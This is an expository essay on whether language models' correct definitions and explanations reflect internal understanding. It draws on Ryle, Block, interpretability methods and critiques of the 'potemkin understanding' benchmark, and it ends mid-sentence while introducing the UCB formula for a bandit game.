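# Whether correct explanations by language models reflect internal understanding

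## What it means for an explanation to reflect understanding

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, which can define technical terms, describe procedures and justify decisions, often as clearly as a textbook. When a person does any of this, listeners normally conclude that the person understands the subject. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the same conclusion is justified for a model, partly because "explanation" and "understanding" each have several meanings.

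In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, what an ABAB rhyming scheme is. It correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing and asked it to fill the gap so that the poem followed the scheme. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o supplied "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

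This one poem is weak evidence, because "soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", which end the other two lines. The model may simply have matched the wrong sound, as a hurried person might. Mancoridis and colleagues hold that no human would give this combination of answers, but their argument rests mainly on tests across 32 concepts. They also argue that a correct definition is strong evidence of understanding in people because people go wrong in few and regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way and will also state the rule wrongly, so a teacher who hears the right rule can skip most of the checking. A model's mistakes need not be consistent in this way. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) adds that listeners habitually judge a speaker's mind by their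 speech. This habit easily misleads them. For example, people attributed intelligence even to Eliza, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s.

### Four kinds of explanation and three questions

People use the word "explanation" for at least four things that a model does. It can define a concept, as GPT-4o did with the ABAB rhyme scheme. It can describe a procedure, such as how to do long division. It can give a rationale, which is reasoning towards a choice, written before or alongside an answer or action. A rationale that runs step by step before the final answer is called a chain of thought. Finally, it can give a self-explanation, which is a report, usually written afterwards, of how it reached an answer.

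A definition is about poems, a procedure is about numbers, and a self-explanation is about the model. A rationale is harder to classify because it argues about the world, but readers also take it as a record of how the model made its choice. For each of the four kinds, we can ask whether the explanation is correct, whether the model can act on it, and whether it describes what happened inside the model, though these questions mean something slightly different in each case.

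| Kind of explanation | Is it correct? | Can the model act on it? | Does it describe what happened inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining a concept | The definition matches accepted usage | The model recognises, writes and repairs examples | The rule in the definition is at work when the model handles examples |
| Describing a procedure | The steps lead to the right result | The model carries out the steps on a new case | The model's own computation goes through those steps |
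| Reasoning towards a choice | The premises are true and support the choice | The model makes the choice its reasoning recommends | The stated reasons produced the choice |
| Reporting how it reached an answer | The method is a valid route to the answer | The model can use the method on similar problems | The method is the one the model used |

A faithful explanation reports the factors or steps that produced the answer. An explanation can be unfaithful even when everything it says about its subject is true. Faithfulness is harder to check than correctness, which can be checked against a textbook, or the model's ability to act on what it wrote, which can be checked with further tests.

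### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers were arguing about the difference between stating how to do something and doing it long before language models existed. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent learns to recite them all but may still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it.

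Ryle argues against the intellectualist, who thinks that acting intelligently comes down to considering the right truths. The intellectualist can reply that the bad player never knew the maxims and had only a set of verbal habits. Sceptics voice a similar suspicion about language models. Ryle answers with a regress. If the player lacks a further truth about how to apply the maxim, he must apply that truth too, which requires another, and so on for ever. A pupil who grasps the premises and the conclusion of an argument, but does not see that the conclusion follows from the premises, is in the same position. When the teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true, he accepts and recites this but still does not see it. However many propositions he accepts, he must still draw the inference himself. Ryle concludes that knowing how to do something is a different kind of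 knowledge from knowing that something is the case, and that it shows in performance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes Ryle's position as the received view. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, traces the current debate to Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who defended the intellectualist view in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Which side is right matters little here, because both must account for the player who can recite but cannot play.

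Some recent work applies the distinction between knowing that and knowing how to models directly. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) reports tests in a simulated market where sellers compete by choosing where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 18.5% to 33.3% of cases, depending on the condition, but executed one only once in 135 attempts. GPT-5-mini did better, and in its best condition it described and executed correct strategies equally often, 25.9% of the time. The paper counts the gap as closed but also lists a 14.8% gap for that condition, which would make sense if the model described a correct strategy without executing one in some tasks and did the reverse in an equal number. Equal averages are therefore weak evidence that the model can execute the strategies it describes. Both models are also small and failed to describe a correct strategy most of the time, so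 the results partly reflect a basic inability to do the task.

A model can also act well but explain badly, so a wrong explanation does not prove incompetence. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models tune compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions) and adjust the settings of machine-learning systems. The models' actions succeeded more often than their explanations, by 31 percentage points, when the causes of success were mostly hidden from them, but their explanations did better by 30 points when the causes were visible. The 95% confidence interval on the total swing between the two conditions runs from 33 to 91 points, and there were only two domains, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

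### Why outputs cannot settle what happened inside

Ryle's test measures performance. A model that defined the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then rhymed correctly every time would pass, but passing would not show how the model did this.

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined a machine that stores every conversation people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words, and a large team picks out the sensible ones in advance. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine looks up the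 conversations that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine always replies sensibly, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

He considers the objection that nobody could build the machine, which by his rough estimate would need 10^1500 stored conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He also does not think the argument is prejudiced against minds unlike ours. Martians who processed information quite differently from humans could be intelligent; the argument excludes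 only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up answers that somebody else worked out. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Faithfulness is a narrower issue that doesn't require settling that dispute. Suppose someone asks Block's machine for 12 times 13 and then asks how it got 156. The programmers may have stored the reply that it multiplied 12 by 10, multiplied 12 by 3 and added the results. The arithmetic is correct, but the reply is a false account of how the machine produced its answer, and its wording would be the same if it were true.

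Language models are not Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table of every conversation. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) treat the lookup table as a null hypothesis to refute with evidence. They take it seriously because models memorise parts of their training text and can reproduce them word for word, but they argue that models also blend learned patterns into new text. They also estimate that large models have between 10^10 and 10^12 adjustable numbers, which is too few to store such a table. Many other processes could still produce the same sentence, and researchers have to look inside a model to tell which one it uses.

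### What goes on inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for instance, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two main parts.

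The first part consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For every token, a head scores that token and the ones before it, then mixes in information from each in proportion to its score. At the gap in the poem, a head could in principle bring in the sound of "out" from two lines above. The second part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately and contains many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the incoming vector x by its own weights w, adds a constant b and passes the sum through a fixed curve φ, so its output is φ(w·x + b). Roughly, it responds strongly to one pattern of numbers and weakly to others. Activations are the numbers that all these parts compute while the model processes a particular input, so they change with every word, while the weights stay fixed across texts.

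After the last layer, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score z and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, a process called next-token prediction. Training begins with random weights. Given "The cat is on the", the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this billions of times. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, often by rewarding the kinds of answers that human reviewers prefer.

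No step in this basic recipe compares a self-explanation with the activations behind the answer. A model can learn to explain long division well from explanations that people wrote, whether or not it divides that way itself. However, training a model to predict tokens does not rule out understanding, because the objective does not specify what mechanisms the model forms to meet it. Millière and Buckner use the term Redescription Fallacy for the argument that a model cannot understand anything because it *only* predicts tokens. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

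### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Researchers have three basic ways of finding out, and the rhyme example shows how each would work.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect specific information in a model's activations. For example, researchers could run the model on many unfinished poems, record the activations at the gap, and train a probe to predict the rhyme sound that the scheme requires. If the probe succeeds on new poems, the activations contain that information, but this does not show that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on recent philosophical work that sets a stricter standard, under which an internal state represents something only if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour.

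Ablation means switching off parts of the network, such as by setting the outputs of certain heads or neurons to zero, and seeing which abilities disappear. It can show that the model needs a part for a task, but not, by itself, what the part contributes. Cutting a radio's power cable silences it, for example, even though the cable only supplies power. If an ability survives, that may be because other parts took over.

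Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a model might complete a rhyming poem whose first line ends in "out" in one run and "low" in the other. If copying the activations from one place in the "low" run makes the model finish the "out" poem with "slow", then those activations helped cause the choice of rhyme. This result holds for the prompts and places the researchers tried, and it does not explain the rest of the computation.

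### A working sense of internal understanding

From here on, internal understanding means that one internal structure supports both a model's explanation of an idea and its varied uses of that idea. The structure a model uses to state the ABAB rule would also guide it when it completes a poem or judges someone else's. Block's machine fails this standard because, if we deleted every stored conversation in which it defines ABAB, it could still produce ABAB poems from the others. In a model that meets the standard, damage to the shared structure should harm both the definition and the poems. Beckmann and Queloz, who sort understanding into tiers that run from concepts through facts to principles, start from a similar idea, that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts are connected. They also find that memorised fragments and rules of thumb persist alongside more unified mechanisms,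 so a model could meet the standard for one task and miss it for another.

If explaining a task and doing it had to use exactly the same machinery, people's explanations would not reflect understanding either. Mahowald and colleagues review evidence that the human brain's language network is largely separate from the systems for arithmetic and logic. Patients who have lost nearly all their language to a stroke can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. A healthy chess player who explains her moves is presumably using one system to talk and others to play, but this is no reason to deny that she understands chess. Similarly, having separate machinery for wording explanations doesn't count against a model's understanding, provided that its explanations and its performance draw on something in common.

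Some philosophers would require more. As Chacón Sartori summarises them, John Searle holds that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols by rule, and Stevan Harnad holds that symbols get their meaning from a connection to the world through the senses and the body. No arrangement of a text model's activations would satisfy Searle. Chacón Sartori's own requirement is that the explanation match the facts and that the action be based on it. Other philosophers would require less. Daniel Dennett accepted talk of beliefs and reasons wherever it helps to predict what a system will do. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes as an opponent, thought that a robot which behaved like a speaker in all essential ways should be credited with knowing the language just as a human would be, however different its internals. On Dummett's view, "soft" already counts as evidence against GPT-4o's understanding,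 without any need to examine the model's internals.

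## Defining a concept correctly and failing to use it

GPT-4o's "soft" may have been an isolated mistake. To draw a broader conclusion, we need to state exactly when a correct definition is good evidence of understanding, and count how often a model that defines a concept correctly then misuses it. Mancoridis and colleagues used a little set theory to state the conditions, and a benchmark and two automatic tests to measure the misuse. The headline numbers from these measurements are easy to misread.

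### Why a definition is good evidence about people

For the concept of a haiku, X is the set of all relevant strings, including every definition someone might offer and every poem someone might call a haiku. An interpretation f is a function that marks each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation, f∗, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation a human might hold, including f∗ and all the ways humans might misunderstand haiku.

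Nobody can test a student on every string in X. A keystone is a minimal set S of strings such that any f in F_h that agrees with f∗ on all of S must be f∗. If people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, S can be very small. Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways: some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three short lines qualify. The table shows how these two groups and an imaginary model classify four strings.

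| String | Correct (f∗) | Believes in 5-8-5 | Accepts any three short lines | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Poem A (5-7-5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Poem B (5-7-5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Poem C (5-8-5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone in this small world who accepts the definition must hold f∗, so the definition is a keystone and the teacher needs to ask nothing else. Poem C alone would also be a keystone, since both mistaken groups wrongly accept it. The model passes either test and then rejects poem B, which is a haiku just as poem A is. No human here answers this way. Mancoridis and colleagues call this pattern potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the legend, and they call poem B, the string the model gets wrong, a potemkin.

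They write F_h for the set of interpretations that people might hold and F_l for the set that a language model might hold, and conclude that exams built for people are valid for models if F_l = F_h. A slightly weaker condition would be enough. Models need only make no mistakes that people don't make, even if they avoid some that people do. If models do make other mistakes, a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should still get about 95% of similar questions right. But employers and patients care about the broader ability that the exam is meant to measure, and the mark is then only weak evidence of that ability.

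*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions too. If even one student recites the definition by rote and judges poems exactly as the model does in the table, F_h contains the model's column. The definition is then no longer a keystone, and the examiner has to add poem B. The model's verdict on poem B is still wrong, but it is no longer a potemkin, because a human shares it. Ryle's chess pupil, who recited every maxim and played badly, would be such a student. Whether definitions are keystones therefore depends on facts about people, and Mancoridis and colleagues did not test any people. They write that "we have faith that humans who can clearly define" a haiku have understood it.

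Queloz and Beckmann (2026) make a weaker claim that still stands in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They accept that human brains also do many things at once, but hold that in people the abilities to explain, predict and diagnose "keep company reliably enough" for evidence of one to count as evidence of the others. They think the same inference is hazardous for language models, whose outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. They add that a bad answer does not prove that the model lacks a good procedure, since a poor mechanism can override a sound one. If they are right, models would have to misapply the concepts they can define much more often than people do, and showing this would require counting such errors in both.

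### The benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they looked at how it did on three kinds of task. In classification, the model classified an example as a true instance of the concept or not. In generation, it wrote an instance that met extra conditions, such as a given theme or a required word. In editing, it changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku. They reported 3,159 labelled answers, although their counts for the three tasks (2,030, 224 and 791) add up to 3,045.

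The potemkin rate is the share of these further questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. Across all the models, it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is higher only because it is scaled differently. Classification questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing gets half of them right, and Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification rates so that 1 represents chance. The models therefore got about 27.5% of the classification questions wrong, compared with 40% for both generating and editing.

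The doubling has a reasonable motive. If a model either knows an answer or guesses with a 50% chance of being right, and it gets 27.5% wrong, then it is guessing on 55% of the questions. But printing doubled and undoubled columns side by side causes confusion. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* calls the doubling a way to inflate the numbers and halves all three columns, to 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20. Only the first should be halved. According to the original table's caption, the scaling applies only to classification, and a model that has to write or repair a sonnet does not have a 50% chance of succeeding by luck. In the conference version, Mancoridis and colleagues also mistakenly give the overall classification rate as 0.44, although the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55, which is the figure in the appendix.

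Results vary considerably across the three domains. The next table shows the share of wrong answers in each domain, as a simple average of the seven models' rates. The classification rates were originally doubled, so they are halved here.

| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

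In game theory, models recognised instances fairly well but were very bad at writing them. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task, and GPT-4o failed 78%. But the generation tasks required more than knowing the concept. In one, the model had to invent a game with a mixed strategy Nash equilibrium in which Player 1 plays action A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. In such an equilibrium, both players choose at random and neither can gain by changing the odds, so Player 2 must be indifferent between her two actions. If her payoffs from them are a and b when Player 1 plays A, and c and d when he plays B, then 0.3a + 0.7c must equal 0.3b + 0.7d. Player 1 must also be indifferent between his actions. An economics student who knows what a mixed equilibrium is could still get this wrong without pen and paper.

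One of the conditions looks impossible to meet. For symmetric games, a prompt could require all the numbers in the payoff matrix, across both players, to be different. In a symmetric game each player faces the same payoffs as the other with the roles swapped, so every number appears at least twice. This could have affected at most seven of the 63 game-theory answers, one for each model, but it shows that a wrong answer in the generation column can have causes other than a misunderstood concept.

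The biases show the opposite pattern, with models writing good examples but classifying examples worse than in the other two domains. Claude-3.5 failed none of its generation or editing tasks on biases. The examples to classify came from 40 posts on the Reddit forum r/AmIOverreacting, which the LessWrong critic thought sounded like a joke. For each post, three psychologists hired through a freelancing site voted on whether the writer showed two particular biases, and the majority vote was treated as the correct answer. In one post, a 19-year-old worries about a girlfriend who never lets him see her phone, and sensible people could disagree about whether he showed naive cynicism (assuming that other people are more selfish than oneself). DeepSeek-R1 got 41% of the bias classifications wrong but only 9% of those in game theory, where economics PhD students had written clear true and false examples.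 Some of its errors on biases are probably reasonable disagreements with the psychologists about the posts.

At least four of the literary techniques (haiku, Shakespearean sonnet, slant rhyme and anapest) depend on sound. A model that reads tokens has no direct access to syllables or stress. A model that miscounts the syllables in a line may still have the right idea of a haiku, much as a person who is hard of hearing may know what a rhyme is.

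None of this explains the stranger failures. GPT-4o correctly stated the triangle inequality, the rule that any two sides of a triangle together are longer than the third. It then could not supply the missing side of a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2, though any length between 5 and 9 would have worked. Another model defined a slant rhyme correctly and offered "glow" and "leather". Mancoridis and colleagues cite such cases in response to the worry that people would fail the tasks too. Each case is persuasive, but they were chosen for being unlike human mistakes, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the 40% is like that. The LessWrong critic, who also wanted a human baseline, guessed that people would get less than 20 to 30% wrong. That seems likely for haiku but much less likely for mixed equilibria.

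### Asking for more than a definition

Few teachers would rely on a definition alone, so Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated longer keystones. A model had to define the concept and then classify k examples correctly, and it counted as understanding the concept only if it also got ten further classification questions right. In the conference version, they report that this measure rose from 0.19 with no examples to 0.40 with four, excluding models that did no better than chance. They call the improvement modest.

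Ten right answers in a row is a strict standard. Someone who gets 95% of such questions right would meet it only about 60% of the time. The increase is also more informative than "modest" suggests. If a model's mistakes fell at random over all the concepts, an accuracy of 72.5% would produce ten right answers in a row only about 4% of the time, and four earlier successes would not help predict the next ten. Both predictions were far off. The models evidently handled some concepts reliably and others badly, and a few extra questions helped distinguish the two. Exams work on people for the same reason, though a student who had passed the longer keystone would presumably do better than 40%.

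Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in mathematics. In *CORE*, they took linear algebra exercises that GPT-4o had failed because of a conceptual error and asked it to describe the concept. It usually did so accurately. For example, it could restate the Rational Root Theorem after misjudging a problem in which the numerator and denominator had been swapped. Because the study started from failures, it doesn't show how often a model that knows a theorem misapplies it, but it does suggest that GPT-4o seldom failed these exercises for lack of a definition.

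Gao and colleagues then tested smaller models more quantitatively, using 1,110 multiple-choice quizzes about the concepts, written with the help of a larger model. They shuffled the answer options three times and gave credit only when a model answered all four versions correctly. The accuracy of Qwen2-Math-7B fell from 74% to 46%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 45% to 20%. They conclude that the models rely on shallow cues. Part of the drop, however, comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model that had an independent 74% chance of getting each version right would get all four right about 31% of the time, while one that firmly knew 74% of the answers would still score 74%. Qwen2-Math-7B's score is roughly a third of the way from 31% to 74%. Sensitivity to the order of the options isn't limited to small models or algebra. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills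 can’t be assessed by current tests* mentions a test of 11 language models in which changing the order affected scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

### Checking a model against its own examples

Someone who believes that haiku have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern is wrong but consistent, since she will accept the poems she writes as haiku. To test whether models' errors are consistent in this way, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether it was an instance. The incoherence score is the share of examples where the model's answer didn't match what it had been asked to write, doubled so that 1 again means random guessing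 and 0 means full consistency, as with the 5-8-5 believer.

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) described an earlier test of this kind in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. They noticed that ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8 and then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They wanted to measure how often a model as "generator" disagrees with the same model as "validator". If they had only asked the validator whether an answer was right, a model that always says yes would have looked perfectly consistent. So for some tasks they randomly asked the generator for either a right or a wrong answer, and for others they gave the validator two options in random order. Chance consistency is 50% in both cases.

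GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time and GPT-3.5 79%. Consistency varied widely by task. GPT-4 reached 95% on factual questions and 94% on rewriting sentences in a different style, but only 62% when it had to change one number in a sum to reach a new total. It scored 52%, about chance, when a request conflicted with a fictional persona. Mancoridis and colleagues found an overall incoherence score of 0.22, which corresponds to 11% mismatches, or 89% consistency on the scale Li and colleagues used. The tasks aren't comparable, so the higher figure doesn't show that models have improved since 2023.

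Scores varied widely around the average of 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude-3.5 scored 0.61, so each gave inconsistent answers about nearly a third of its own examples, while o3-mini scored 0.03. In game theory, Claude-3.5 scored 1.04, slightly worse than random guessing, although it had classified other people's game-theory examples correctly about 79% of the time. A quirk in how it wrote or laid out its examples could explain this as easily as a missing concept.

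Mancoridis and colleagues take these scores as a sign that potemkins come from incoherence as well as from wrong but stable ideas, but the pattern across models gives little support to that claim. Qwen2-VL had the highest potemkin rates in classification and generation and tied for the highest in editing, yet its incoherence score was only 0.13. Claude-3.5 had the lowest rates in generation and editing and one of the two highest incoherence scores. If incoherence were the main source of the failures, we would expect roughly the opposite. On these data, a model's consistency is a poor guide to how well it applies its concepts, though seven models are too few to settle this and the two tests use different examples.

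The abstract goes further and claims "deeper internal incoherence in concept representations", but the study did not examine the inside of any model. Its evidence is that a model gives conflicting answers to two differently worded queries. This would occur if the model had two conflicting representations of the concept, stored its definitions and applications separately, or had one good representation that one of the prompts failed to activate. Distinguishing between these explanations requires probing, ablation and patching.

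It also takes some care to say what consistency should mean. *RankAlign* is a follow-up to Li and colleagues: *RankAlign* (2025) argues that generator and validator should agree over all the candidate answers to a question and not only over the ones the model happens to produce. But a model may seldom produce an answer that it would readily accept. Asked for an example of a noble gas, it will say helium far more often than oganesson, though both are right. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, work out what an ideally rational speaker would do. Let p_V be the probability that the speaker judges an answer right, p_G the probability of giving it when asked for a right answer, and p_G′ the probability of giving it when asked for a wrong one. If the speaker never gives an answer that conflicts with what it was asked for, then

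p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) × r

where r compares how readily the speaker brings up the answer when it is wrong with how readily the speaker brings it up when it is right. If r is close to 1, only the ratio of p_G to p_G′ matters. Oganesson has a tiny p_G, but its p_G′ is tinier still, so a speaker can hardly ever mention it and still be sure that it is a noble gas. The incoherence test avoids this problem because it asks a model only about examples that the model has written itself.

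Training can remove much of the inconsistency. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-30B, an open model, only on pairs in which generator and validator agreed. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, though the training did not tell it which answers were right. Its answers also improved by 16% and its judgements by 6.3%. These gains suggest that generating and validating each drew on some information the other lacked, since one would not expect better answers if agreement were only a surface habit.

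### Is the "lower bound" a lower bound?

The second automatic test starts with questions from MMLU. A model that answers one correctly then writes five new questions on the same concept, answers them, and grades its own answers in a separate query. Mancoridis and colleagues count every grade that differs from the expected one. In their example, Claude is asked how two people are related if one person's father's grandfather and the other person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answers "third cousins", then marks its answer wrong.

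The overall score was 0.62. This score is again doubled, so 31% of the grades differed from what was expected. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They argue that when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and both mistakes show a misunderstanding. The test misses cases where a model answers wrongly and then approves the answer, so the true rate can only be higher.

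That argument gives a lower bound on how often the model makes a mistake in either answering or grading, not on the potemkin rate as the benchmark defines it. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions wrongly and, independently, makes a mistake in 10% of its grades. It will reject 18% of its answers, made up of 9% that are wrong and graded correctly (0.1 × 0.9) and 9% that are correct and graded wrongly (0.9 × 0.1). At least one mistake occurs in 19% of cases, so 18% is a valid lower bound on that figure. But the model answered only 10% of the questions wrongly, so the supposed lower bound is nearly twice the actual rate of wrong answers.

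The deliberately wrong answers distort the score further. A model that approved everything would produce no unexpected grades if it graded only its original answers, so Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model alter its answer "to introduce a subtle error" and then grade the altered version, with "incorrect" as the expected grade. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and approves all 100 answers. It then alters each answer, but 62 of the alterations are so slight that it approves those versions too. That makes 62 unexpected grades out of 200, or 31%. Doubling this gives a score of 0.62, which is the published average, even though the model answered every question correctly.

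Such a model may have overlooked real errors when grading, or it may have failed to insert any, in which case its approval was correct. Either failure could come from a poor grasp of second cousins, but careless reading or a clumsy alteration would produce the same score. The prompt asks for a subtle error that a person who knows the concept would still recognise, and a model may not manage to write one. The prompt also lets the model leave an answer unchanged if it is already wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose own method requests wrong answers, warn that such requests are likely to be a weaker guide to what a model believes than requests for right answers, because developers do not concentrate on them when fine-tuning.

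The grading instructions create a smaller problem in the opposite direction. They require the model to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, is completely correct. A right answer can therefore fail because of a loose phrase in its explanation, which would not show that the model had misunderstood the concept.

The published scores combine the models' grades of their honest answers with their grades of altered ones. It would be astonishing for a model to reject 62% of its honest answers, but a model that overlooks 62% of its own subtle errors may just be proofreading poorly. Because the scores don't separate these cases, the test shows that the models graded their own work unreliably, but not how often they misapplied a concept.

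### Why reasoning models do better on one test than on the other

The last three of the nine models in the table are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering.

| Model | Incoherence score | Self-grading score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
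| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.03 | 0.66 |

The reasoning models average 0.08 on incoherence and the others 0.30, although GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 account for most of the difference. The two groups' self-grading averages are nearly the same, at 0.61 and 0.62. The cleanest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. R1 is more coherent than V3 but clearly worse at self-grading. On the benchmark, R1 classifies somewhat better than V3 and generates about equally well, but it gets 52% of the edits wrong, compared with 36% for V3.

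The LessWrong critic noticed the puzzle and asked for an explanation. One likely reason is that the incoherence test lets a model choose its own examples. A model that thinks first can pick a textbook case, check it before writing it down, and check it again when shown it later. If it reasons well enough to write a clear slant rhyme, it will also recognise one. Self-grading gives the model less freedom to choose easy cases, because the questions have to test the concept and the model has altered half of the answers to contain a subtle error.

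Reasoning might even do some harm. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a test in which models had to accept or reject definitions, some of which the researchers had made false. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the other models rejected. One such definition said that a standby component takes over when a failure occurs, but omitted that the failure must be in the primary component. A model with wide background knowledge can supply the missing detail without noticing that it is missing, and a grader that does this is likely to approve its own subtle errors. In other cases the model pointed out the flaw in its chain of thought but accepted the definition anyway, a small example of the knowing-doing gap. The figure of 78 is hard to interpret without the number of cases that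 went the other way, and rejection by "at least one" other model is an easy condition to meet.

The opposite explanation is also possible. A model that reasons carefully and is told to accept only completely correct answers may reject honest answers that a hastier grader would accept. Separate scores for honest and altered answers would show which of these happened.

### Newer models

All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have published results from the potemkin benchmark, the incoherence test or the self-grading test on models released in 2026. Much stronger models have since replaced these nine, so the rates above can't be taken as the rates of current models. The trend is also hard to guess, because the step from V3 to R1 improved some scores and worsened others.

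Related tests on newer models still find gaps, though some are smaller. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked models to list all the acceptable answers to a problem and, separately, to judge candidate answers one at a time. On one set of algorithmic problems, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing, and Opus only 0.08 lower. Opus had a gap of 0.14 on numerical problems, and both models had large gaps on code. The researchers switched reasoning off to match their other tests, so the figures probably overstate the gap in normal use. Leaving an acceptable answer off a list is also a milder fault than giving a wrong one.

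The widest recent gap is in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how often models correctly identify a character's mental state with how often they correctly use it to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On the SimpleToM benchmark, the difference ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. A Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but applied it correctly only 27.5% of the time. This gap is larger than any average in the potemkin benchmark, and ambiguous Reddit posts cannot explain it. However, the gap varied considerably with the model and the task, and further training closed part of it.

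## Reasoning correctly and acting otherwise

GPT-4o defined the rhyme scheme and wrote the bad rhyme in two separate answers. A rationale puts the knowledge and the choice in one piece of text. Even then, models often work out the right action and take a different one, although they only have to copy the action's name into the last line. Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for the difference between how often a model works out the right action and how often it takes it.

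Earlier studies had blamed the gap between reasoning and action for models' poor play in video games and grid worlds, but those games are too complicated to measure the gap precisely. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler game, in which a formula gives the right action at every step.

### The bandit and the formula

The game is a multi-armed bandit. A player faces several buttons, each of which pays a random amount around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. Pressing the button that has paid best so far earns money now, but trying another might reveal a better one. A language model plays by reading a list of its past presses and rewards, writing some reasoning, and then naming a button.

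The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, is a standard way to play. At step t it gives each button a the score

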